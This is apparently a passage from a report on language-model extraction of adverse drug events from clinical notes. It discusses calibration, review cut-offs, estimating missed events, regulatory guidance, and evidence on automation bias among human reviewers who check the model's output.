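If a note reads "rash, possibly from amoxicillin", the doctor is unsure whether the drug caused the rash, but a model can assign a 99% probability that the note expresses doubt. The Boston immunotherapy system described earlier extracts the doctor's certainty as a separate field. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for the system's annotators had to cover the difference between a confirmed diagnosis and one that the doctor is only considering.

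Discarding events with low model confidence removes probable extraction errors. A team that confuses model confidence with the doctor's certainty could instead discard genuine suspicions, which safety databases collect.

Hedged wording also makes the model's confidence less reliable. In the radiology reports that Shrestha and Kim studied, models did worst on findings the radiologist had described as uncertain. A model might label a finding as definitely present, with high confidence, when the report said it could not be excluded.

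### Published calibration results

Few evaluations of ADE extraction report calibration, and none seem to cover hospital notes or social media posts. The closest evidence comes from other medical texts. Shrestha and Kim extracted medical terms from 1,000 FDA drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) extracted the findings that doctors need for clinical risk scores, recording each as present or absent. The table gives the ECE before any correction.

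| Text | Model | Source of confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels, adverse reactions section | GPT-4.1 | Token probabilities | 0.012 |
| Drug labels, paediatric use section | GPT-4.1 | Token probabilities | 0.214 |
| X-ray reports, all findings | GPT-4.1 | Token probabilities | 0.147 |
| X-ray reports, all findings | Llama-4-Maverick | Token probabilities | 0.085 |
| X-ray reports, uncertain findings | GPT-4.1 | Token probabilities | 0.525 |
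| X-ray reports, uncertain findings | Llama-4-Maverick | Token probabilities | 0.396 |
| Findings for risk scores | Haiku 4.5 | Stated by the model | 0.014 |
| Findings for risk scores | Qwen3.5-9B | Token probabilities | 0.048 |

The first row is only weak evidence of excellent calibration on adverse reactions. About 98.7% of those 63,442 extractions were correct, so a model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.013. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which extractions were correct. Drug labels also list known reactions in standard language, which is much easier to read than a clinical note.

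GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. A correction fitted to one kind of text could therefore make the confidence scores less accurate on another.

Haiku 4.5's result shows that stated confidence can be well calibrated, despite the poor results on exam questions and device reports. Deciding whether a text mentions a finding is simpler than answering an exam question, which may explain the difference. *Unknown is not normal* also tested two corrections, each fitted on 30% of the data and evaluated on the rest. Temperature scaling uses one fixed number to make every confidence score more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from confidence to actual accuracy. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.002 for both models, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.003 for Haiku but only to 0.033 for Qwen. The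 data for fitting and testing came from the same source, so the corrections might work less well at another hospital.

In a drug safety study, Hakim and colleagues found that their translation model was more uncertain about the reports it got right, and suggest that it may be most confident in the cases it is most likely to get wrong. *MALADE* (2024) describes an older system that judges whether a class of drugs raises the risk of a harm, and calls its confidence scores well calibrated. It bases this on AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90 for two versions of GPT-4, but these show only that the scores rank the answers well, since halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged. The system's formula also turns the answer "increases the risk", given with 10% confidence, into a probability of 70%.

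### Answering only when the score is high enough

If a model's confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, a program can accept the high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps errors within a limit the user sets. This limit holds on average for new cases if they come from the same population as the labelled ones.

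Shrestha and Kim used half of the extracted terms to choose the cut-off and the other half to test it. For the X-ray reports, they allowed 10% of the accepted terms to be wrong. Their percentages give these approximate counts for every 1,000 terms that a model extracted:

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in total | 198 | 151 |
| Accepted without review | 407 | 804 |
| Wrong among those accepted | 50 | 105 |
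| Sent to a person | 593 | 196 |
| Wrong among those sent | 148 | 46 |

With GPT-4.1, people would have to review more than half of the terms, and about three quarters of the terms they reviewed would be correct. Neither model met the error limit, as 12.4% of the terms accepted from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama were wrong. The researchers picked the lowest cut-off that met the limit on the first half of the data, which left no margin for chance. When they lowered the limit to 5%, no cut-off met it, so every term went to a person for review.

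The drug labels also had a 5% limit. The adverse reactions section met it without a cut-off, but 60% of the drug interactions and all the paediatric terms needed human review.

This method limits only false extractions. GPT-4.1 had already missed 14% and Llama 18% of the labelled terms in the X-ray reports, and raising the cut-off can only add to those misses.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a model scores each note for how likely it is to contain an ADE, and people read every note above a cut-off. The table shows invented results for such a model on 10,000 notes, of which 200 contain an ADE.

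| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Notes to read | ADEs missed | Precision | Precision if half the notes had an ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 99% | 218 | 80 | 55% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 95% | 650 | 40 | 25% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 80% | 2,150 | 10 | 9% | 83% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 means reading 432 more notes to find 40 more ADEs, or about 11 notes for each. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 means reading 50 more notes for each additional ADE.

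The last column shows why a cut-off chosen on an enriched sample can fail. If a team wants at least 80% precision and tests the model on a sample in which half the notes contain an ADE, it would choose a cut-off of 0.2. In routine use, 91% of the flags at that cut-off would be false.

The scores themselves also lose their meaning. If the model was well calibrated on the half-and-half sample, its scores can be converted with this formula, where odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

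odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of an event in use ÷ odds of an event in the sample)

In a sample where half the notes contain an adverse drug event (ADE), a score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of notes contain an ADE in use, the odds for the same score fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. This calculation assumes that notes with an ADE look the same in both settings, and that notes without one do too.

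CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) warns that sensitivity can look too high on a test set enriched for adverse events, because events that are hard to recognise are less likely to be included. For example, if a team finds its test notes by searching for "cough", it will miss a note that describes a cough only as "barking all night".

### When the notes change

A cut-off can also stop working at the hospital where the team chose it. If a new template adds a list of possible reactions to every infusion note, scores may rise for patients who had no reaction. The Boston system's F1 fell on new notes, and its developers attributed the drop partly to templates.

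Gallifant and colleagues propose several checks for that system in their *Field Guide*:

- Every week, the model labels a fixed set of notes again. A fall in F1 of 5% or more triggers an alert.
- People label 20 notes a day. An alert follows if their disagreement with the model rises by 10 percentage points or more.
- A program measures how far the wording of new notes has moved from that of older ones. An alert follows if the difference stays unusually large for two weeks in a row.
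- When the supplier releases a new model, 5% of the notes also go through it, so that staff can compare the answers before switching.

The first check can detect a change in the model but not in the notes, because the test notes stay the same. The team had not evaluated any of these checks when it proposed them.

The team also set performance requirements before putting the system into use. Over 12 weeks, F1 for detecting any reaction was 0.91 against a minimum of 0.75, precision was 0.92 against a minimum of 0.80, and people overruled the system on 2% of notes, against a limit of 10%. These results do not include sensitivity, so they don't show how many reactions the system missed.

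### Estimating misses from unflagged notes

Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 50,000 notes, and reviewers find that 800 of the flags are real. Precision is 27%. To find out how many events the model missed, someone has to read some of the other 47,000 notes:

1. Reviewers read 500 unflagged notes, chosen at random, and find 2 events, a rate of 0.4%.
2. At that rate, the 47,000 unflagged notes contain about 188 events.
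3. There are therefore about 988 events in total, and the model found 800 of them, a sensitivity of 81%.

This estimate is based on only two events. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 500 is about 0.05% to 1.44%, or 23 to 676 missed events, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 54% to 97%. Increasing the sample size narrows this range slowly.

| Unflagged notes read | Events found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
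|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100% | 70% to 100% |
| 500 | 2 | 81% | 54% to 97% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 81% | 68% to 91% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 81% | 73% to 87% |

Even if reviewers find no missed events in 500 unflagged notes, the model could still be missing three events in ten. In the last row, reviewers read more unflagged notes than flagged ones. Reviewers who read 20 notes a day, as in Boston, would find a missed event about once every 12 days, even if all 20 were unflagged.

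Reviewers can make better use of their time by sampling more notes from just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results from each score range by the number of notes in it. They still need to read some notes with very low scores, because these could contain reactions the model doesn't recognise.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every event in the notes they read. If they catch only 80%, the estimate of missed events rises from 188 to 235, and sensitivity falls to 77%.

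### What CIOMS and the regulators ask for

The CIOMS report is the most detailed of the guidance documents on AI in drug safety discussed here. A working group of regulators, companies and academics wrote it, and it was published on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*. The report is final but not legally binding, and it sets out principles instead of technical limits.

CIOMS asks organisations to decide what performance is acceptable before they test a system. The test texts should be new to the developers and cover the drugs, events, languages and kinds of reporter that the system will meet. Organisations should measure performance at the cut-off they intend to use, and read examples of right and wrong answers as well as check the overall scores. A system that misses an obvious case may lose its users' trust even if its sensitivity is excellent.

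CIOMS accepts test sets enriched for rare events but asks teams to acknowledge the enrichment and consider how it distorts the results. It recommends measuring precision by running the model on a random sample and checking everything it flags. These checks can't measure sensitivity, and the team has to repeat or extend them if the model changes.

The CIOMS report suggests starting with a high share of human review and reducing it as the results hold up. If a program that identifies serious cases starts to miss some, staff could review every case it marked as non-serious until they understand why. After any update, they should focus their checks on what changed. The report also lists confidence scores as one way to reduce risk and describes systems that pass difficult cases to a specialist.

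Human oversight can mean that a person takes part in each decision, or that people monitor a system that works on its own. CIOMS says oversight should match the harm that an undetected error could do. Some oversight is always necessary, and an organisation that leaves people out of a major process should justify this with a risk assessment. CIOMS also warns that people are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones.

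The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have published documents that cover more than drug safety. CIOMS cites the FDA's as draft guidance from January 2025. In it, the FDA asks developers to define the question a model will help answer and exactly how they will use the model, and then to assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. By that standard, a model that decides which notes nobody will read carries more risk than one that suggests a MedDRA code for a person to approve.

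The EMA's document is a reflection paper from September 2024, which explains the agency's thinking and is not binding. Both agencies may have changed their positions since then. Bryant (2026), a manager at the software company ArisGlobal, also cites a joint document from the two agencies, so a company writing a validation plan should check the agencies' websites for newer versions.

The CIOMS report describes a drug company that has used AI to translate case reports since 2021. Human translators still check every translation, and fewer than 10% now need a correction. The team is considering checking only a sample, which would let it estimate how often the translations are wrong, but errors in the unchecked ones would remain.

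An unnamed regulator uses a program to find duplicates among more than 30 million reports, and about 8,000 more arrive each day. People can't confirm all of the program's output. The program outperformed the regulator's earlier methods in testing, but the regulator did not yet have a solid plan for checking that it continues to do so.

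## How reviewers' own errors change when a model assists them

A reviewer who checks a model's output corrects some of its mistakes and accepts others. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In adverse event work, it can lead a reviewer to keep a false event because the model listed it, or to overlook a real one because the model missed it.

### Three workflows and a formula

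Teams can divide the work in three ways:

- **Flagged text only.** Reviewers see the notes or sentences that the model flagged and nothing else.
- **Prefilled labels.** Reviewers open the whole note with the model's labels already in place, and accept, change or delete them.
- **Reading first.** Reviewers read the note and record their own answer, then compare it with the model's.

One formula gives the share of real events that the model and the reviewer find between them:

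team sensitivity = s·a + (1 − s)·c

The team's sensitivity depends on the model's sensitivity, the share of the model's correct flags that the reviewer accepts, and the share of its misses that the reviewer finds. When reviewers see only flagged text, they find none of the misses, so the team's sensitivity can't be higher than the model's, and it drops below the model's whenever a reviewer rejects a correct flag.

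The table uses invented values. The reviewer accepts 95% of correct flags, and would find 80% of the events when working alone.

| Workflow | Share of the model's misses found (c) | Team sensitivity, model at 80% | Team sensitivity, model at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged text only | 0% | 76% | 57% |
| Prefilled labels, quick look at the rest | 30% | 82% | 69% |
| Prefilled labels, careful look at the rest | 60% | 88% | 81% |
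| Reading first | 75% | 91% | 87% |

With the weaker model, a reviewer who only glances at the unlabelled text finds fewer events than the same reviewer would with no model at all. If u is the reviewer's sensitivity when working alone, assistance helps only when

c > (u − s·a) ÷ (1 − s)

The reviewer has to find more than 20% of the misses from the model at 80%, and more than about 58% of those from the model at 60%. In the table, c is 75% for reading first, not 80%, because events that a model misses are probably harder than average for people too.

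The number of false events left after review depends on the share of wrong flags that reviewers accept. In the 1,000-note example, the model raised 80 correct flags and 45 wrong ones. If reviewers accept 95% of the correct flags and 17% of the wrong ones, precision rises from 64% to about 90%. If they instead accept half of the wrong ones, it rises only to about 77%.

### A randomised trial in Boston

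The most careful test of prefilled labels on adverse events is the last phase of the immunotherapy study by Gallifant and colleagues. Twenty-one research staff enrolled, and four withdrew before starting. The 17 who finished were 16 clinical research coordinators, who collect data for trials, and one research nurse. After an hour's training, each labelled ten notes with the model's help and ten without.

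The trial was a crossover, so each person used both methods and served as their own comparison. The researchers matched two sets of ten notes for length, complexity and number of reactions, then randomly assigned each person to one of four sequences to balance the order of the methods and the set of notes used with each.

| Measure | Without the model | With the model | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
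| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds | below 0.001 |
| Notes with all six current grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% | 0.045 |
| Severity grades right | 0.800 | 0.843 | 0.79 |
| Attribution labels right | 0.864 | 0.928 | below 0.001 |
| Certainty labels right | 0.798 | 0.855 | 0.02 |
| Agreement on current grades, note set A (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.85 | not tested |
| Agreement on current grades, note set B (alpha) | 0.51 | 0.82 | not tested |

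The median time fell by 43.5% with the model, but this reduction can't all be attributed to the model because staff used different software for the two groups of notes. They typed their labels into a spreadsheet when working without the model, but with it they used a purpose-built program that highlighted the evidence in the note, had keyboard shortcuts and filled in the fields. Comparing the program with and without the model's suggestions would show how much time the suggestions save. Of the 17 staff, 15 preferred working with the program and model together.

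With the model, the share of notes with all six current grades right rose from 33 of 170 to 44 of 170, which was just statistically significant. The share of individual grades that were right rose by four percentage points, which was far from significant. The results differ in significance mainly because of the choice of test. For individual grades, Gallifant and colleagues counted how many people did better with the model and ignored by how much. Eight did better, six did worse and two did the same, but at least 12 of the 14 who changed would have had to improve for the result to be significant. The trial therefore gives weak evidence that the model improved grading, and it can't rule out a small gain or no gain.

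The improvement in attribution, which records whether the doctor blamed the cancer drug, is much more convincing. This test can give a P value as low as the published one (0.00003) only if all 16 people in the analysis did better with the model. This fits the model's performance on its own, since it read attribution well and graded severity poorly on the older notes.

Even with a model's help, three in four notes had at least one wrong grade. This is roughly what to expect from six independent labels that are each right about 80% of the time, because all six would be right for about 26% of notes (0.8⁶).

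### Agreement through shared mistakes

The largest change in the trial was in agreement between staff. With the model, Krippendorff's alpha for current grades rose by 0.63 on one set of notes and 0.31 on the other, while accuracy on those grades rose only from 76% to 81%. If two people's mistakes were independent, that gain in accuracy would raise the share of grades they both get right from 58% to 65%. Those seven points are too few to explain the rise in alpha, so much of the extra agreement probably came from staff making the same mistakes on the same labels.

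Suppose the model fills in grade 2 for a case of colitis that should be grade 3. Three reviewers who might have answered 2, 3 and 4 on their own all accept the model's answer, so they agree perfectly on a wrong grade.

Gallifant and colleagues think staff probably anchored on the model's suggestions, starting from each one and seldom moving far from it. They acknowledge that this could make reviewers complacent, and that their trial was not designed to distinguish better consistency from complacency. Their main results don't show how often staff corrected a wrong suggestion or added an event the model had missed, so neither a nor c can be calculated.

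Shared mistakes also weaken the usual safeguard of having two people label the same text. If both reviewers accept the same wrong prefilled label, an adjudicator has no disagreement to settle. Reviewers who start from scratch are more likely to disagree about a hard case.

The trial probably also showed the model at its best. The 20 notes came from the older collection used to develop and test the system, where its scores were much higher than on the notes it processed in 2025. Staff who use it on new notes will see more wrong suggestions, and the trial can't show how many of those they would catch.

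### Three months of routine use

Before the trial, two coordinators used the program for three months on charts for a separate study, and both labelled the same 299 notes. Their agreement on severity grades had a kappa of 0.80 overall. It fell to 0.55 for notes 101 to 150, then recovered to between 0.71 and 0.93.

Each coordinator agreed more closely with the model (average kappa 0.89) than with the other coordinator. This could mean that the model was usually right, or that both coordinators relied on it. The field study can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared the coordinators only with each other and with the model.

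Time per note averaged 161 seconds. Gallifant and colleagues calculated that this was about 3.7 times faster than working unaided, but their unaided time of 600 seconds was an estimate. The randomised trial measured a much smaller saving. But the coordinators got faster over the three months, so a trial in which each person labels only ten notes with the program may understate how much time practised users save.

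### Skin reactions at the same hospital group

A smaller study, *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026), looked at whole patients instead of single notes. The task was to determine whether each of 160 patients who had received the same kind of cancer drug had developed an immune reaction of the skin. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients gave the reference answers.

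The four reviewers were not dermatologists but had training in recognising these reactions. Two read the notes unaided. The other two saw GPT-4o's yes-or-no answer and the passages supporting it, and could accept or change the answer.

| | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement within the pair (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

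The assisted pair missed 9% of the reactions and the unaided pair 21%. Because the pairs were different people, with only two in each, one careful reviewer could account for much of the gap. A crossover like the Boston trial would have avoided this problem.

The time saved is also uncertain. According to the paper's text, assistance cut the average review time by about half, but a figure legend gives 15 minutes without assistance and 10 with it, a cut of a third. Both estimates are based on reviewers' recollections in a later survey.

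Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o alone on a separate sample of 100, where its sensitivity was 0.82. As an illustration, that number can go into the formula. If the assisted pair accepted every correct answer from the model, then

0.91 = 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × c

and c is 0.5, so the reviewers found about half of what the model missed. If they accepted only 95% of its correct answers, they must have found about 73% of its misses. The estimate is fragile, because the model's sensitivity comes from other patients and a change of five points in a moves c by more than 20. It does suggest that reviewers with prefilled answers can still do a fair amount of searching of their own, at least when they know they are in a study.

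### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

Neither study of immune reactions reports what happened when the model was wrong, but experiments on other tasks do, because their researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) is the closest study to drug safety, though it predates current language models. Eighteen doctors and senior medical students marked medical terms in clinical notes and matched each to a concept in a dictionary of more than 400,000. Some of them worked with labels that a program had already filled in for about three quarters of the terms. The pre-filled phrases were all marked correctly, and 85% of their labels were right.

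Reviewers accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. They also accepted a median of 17% of the wrong labels, with individuals ranging from 8% to 58%. How well a reviewer did the task without help did not predict how many wrong labels they accepted. For a patient with a persistent cough, the program suggested "persistence", which the dictionary defines as a mental trait, and 10 reviewers accepted it.

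Reviewers who worked with the program's suggestions found 58% of the terms it had not marked, while reviewers without suggestions found 74%. Those with suggestions had not noticed that they were missing more of these terms, and all of them said afterwards that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

With the measured values, the formula gives a team sensitivity of roughly 0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.58, or 89%, with suggestions. Without them, people found 89% of the terms that the program would have marked and 74% of the others, or about 85% of all terms. So the suggestions helped overall, although people searched less. If those rates stayed the same and the program marked fewer terms, the benefit would disappear at a model sensitivity of about 62%. This threshold is rough because only three people worked without suggestions. Some models tested on clinical notes fall below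 it, including the GPT models at Vanderbilt, and others, such as o1, are well above it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked figures supposedly extracted by AI against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could plant particular mistakes. The table combines these results with those of the 2021 study and gives a rough equivalent in adverse event work.

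| Wrong suggestion | Accepted | Similar mistake in adverse event work |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 18% | Misspelt drug name |
| Real number from the wrong year or row | 23% | Event tied to the wrong drug |
| Number that breaks a written rule of the task | 69% | Warning recorded as an event |
| Wrong dictionary label for a medical term | 17% | Wrong MedDRA term |
| Phrase that should not be marked at all | 33% | Symptom of the illness marked as a side effect |

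People were good at catching mistakes they could see by comparing two things on the screen, but did badly when they had to apply a definition. This is a concern for drug safety because most false alarms from strong models are of the second type, such as a precaution labeled as a reaction.

In half of the experiment, participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. In MedDRA coding, too, replacing a suggestion takes more work than accepting it, because a reviewer can accept a term with one click but must search a dictionary of about 80,000 terms to replace it.

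Participants who distrusted AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference.

### When the model is silent

Reviewers' tendency to search less when AI assists them is easiest to measure in breast screening, where radiologists mark cancers on X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed. Eye tracking showed that they looked less, and for shorter periods. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the radiologists handled false flags well, but warned that cases where the AI flags nothing may be the riskiest.

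If a model finds 80% of events and a reviewer accepts 95% of its correct flags, the formula gives a team sensitivity of 90% when c is 71%, the X-ray value without AI, and 84% when c is 39%, the value with AI. These values may not apply to clinical notes, which reviewers read from top to bottom instead of scanning like an image. The 2021 study found a smaller drop in text, from 74% to 58%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier breast screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion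 was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A reviewer who does this has a low value of *a* in the formula and discards events that the model got right.

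### Doctors given wrong advice by ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary advice, and the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

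Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The gap on the three altered cases was presumably larger, perhaps 23 points before adjustment if the errors had no effect on the other three. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors in the second group never saw the errors.

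The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

Reviewers should also catch invented events more easily than doctors catch wrong diagnoses, because a reviewer who doubts that a patient had a rash can search the note for it, while a doctor can't look up the right diagnosis in the case description. Judging whether a drug caused an event is the review task most like the trial's, since the note often doesn't contain the answer.

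### Two tools at the FDA

Reviewers can also err by rejecting a tool that works. The FDA has spent more than a decade building software to help its safety reviewers assess case reports. Ball, Talal and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify* (2024) why the staff accepted one program and not another. Both programs predate the use of large language models for this work.

The program that staff accepted looks for duplicates, meaning two or more reports of the same event in the same patient. Reviewers used to find these by comparing rows in spreadsheets. The program compares much the same details and displays them so that a reviewer can confirm a match quickly. Reviewers tried it on their own cases for six months, and most said they were likely or very likely to use it. Several described it as a second check on their own search, and one wrote that it "identified duplicates I would have missed".

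The other program judged how likely it was that the drug had caused the event. Reviewers doubted that a computer could do the task they found hardest. They also objected that the program ignored what they knew from outside the report, such as the patient's other illnesses and what those usually lead to. One proposed use was to sort reports by whether they had enough information to assess. Reviewers worried that an important report would be sorted wrongly, and asked to see the parts of the calculation as well as its result.

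Their worry matches the formula, because sorting reports and leaving one pile unread is the flagged-text workflow, in which c is zero. Several reviewers who used the duplicate finder also kept doing their own searches, so they might still find a duplicate that the program missed. Ball and colleagues also point out that a mistake about duplicates does less harm than a mistake about cause.

Ball and colleagues' account shows that a program can perform adequately in tests and still go unused. They did not measure how many errors reviewers made with either tool. Acceptance is not evidence that a tool is accurate, and the FDA's reviewers may have been too harsh on the causality program.

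### Showing the evidence

One remedy is to show reviewers the passage behind each label. Staff in the Boston trial said they valued the highlighted text, which let them check a label without rereading the whole note. The assisted reviewers in the study of skin reactions also saw supporting passages. Neither study compared versions with and without highlighting, so nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from the highlighting.

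Highlighting the passage that supports each label should help reviewers most with invented events, because a label with no supporting passage is easy to reject. It cannot help them find events the model missed, because those have no highlight. It may make reviewers more likely to overlook those events by drawing their attention to the highlighted sentences, although no study of adverse events has tested this.

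A model's written explanations are riskier for reviewers than quotations from the note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explaining a model's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A fluent explanation of why amoxicillin probably caused a rash may convince a reviewer who would otherwise have noticed in the note that the rash came first.

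Confidence flags did not change how often people accepted wrong labels in the 2021 study. One group saw a mark on each label that showed whether the program was sure of it. Labels marked as sure were right 90% of the time and the others 70%, but people said they mostly ignored the marks. Using confidence scores to send cases to a different queue may work better than showing them beside the labels, because it doesn't rely on reviewers noticing them.

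### Planting errors on purpose

A team can measure its reviewers' vigilance by inserting false events into the model's output and counting how many the reviewers accept. The 2021 study also proposed telling reviewers each time they accepted a false event, but did not test this.

Beck and colleagues tested whether encountering errors early makes people more careful. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. The two groups did equally well on the next seven suggestions. Nobody told the participants about the early errors, so the experiment does not show whether feedback would help.

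Planted errors measure only how many false events reviewers accept. To measure c, a team has to hide some of the model's correct labels. The 2021 study came close to this in an earlier round, in which people highlighted a term and picked from ten suggested labels. For one group, the researchers removed the right label from some of the lists. The group found the right label for 53% of those terms, compared with 76% for people who had the full list or no list. The group also searched the dictionary less often for those terms than for terms where the program usually failed, apparently because they expected the list to contain the right label.

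Tests that hide some of a model's labels will tend to overestimate how well reviewers catch the events it misses. The hidden events are ones that the model found, and these are probably easier to spot than its real misses.

The number of planted errors also needs to be fairly large. If a reviewer accepts 8 of 50 (16%), the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 8% to 29%. And someone has to remove every planted event before the records reach the safety database.

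### Reading before looking

If suggestions anchor reviewers, showing them later might help, but the evidence is mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with the help of AI. Participants, including doctors, were more likely to defer to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did, which is relevant because junior staff and coordinators do much of the labelling in the studies described here.

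*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between showing doctors a model's opinion before or after they gave their own. In the trial, 70 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The three-point difference was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The researchers did not plant errors, and the model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so doctors lost little by following its advice closely. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad.

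In the study, when doctors entered their own three diagnoses first, all three appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model seems to have anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. For a second reading to be independent, the program must produce its labels before it receives the reviewer's, and withhold them until the reviewer has finished.

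Seeing the model's answer can also make a reviewer abandon a correct one. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In adverse event work, a reviewer who has found a subtle reaction might delete it because the model did not list it. A program could guard against this by having a colleague check every event that only the reviewer found, rather than asking the reviewer to reconsider.

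### Keeping the skill

All of these workflows assume that reviewers could find the events on their own. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that this ability fades when a machine does most of the work, and that a better machine can make this worse by giving people less reason to practise. In their worked example, an organisation with a very good automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker is running and 21.5% when it first fails. With a less informative checker, the same organisation keeps its staff in practice and catches 75% after a failure. These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from measurements.

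The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After several centres introduced AI to help spot these growths, doctors found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in how hard the doctors looked could also explain the drop.

Gan and Gan cite American rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A drug safety team could similarly keep its reviewers in practice by having each one read a random share of notes before seeing any labels. Those readings would show how many of the model's misses reviewers find on their own, which is c without the effect of the suggestions.

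Based on the median times from the Boston trial, reading one note in five without the model would raise the average from 242 seconds to about 279, plus the time needed to compare the two sets of labels. An average of 279 seconds would still be about a third less than the 428 seconds that staff took without the model.
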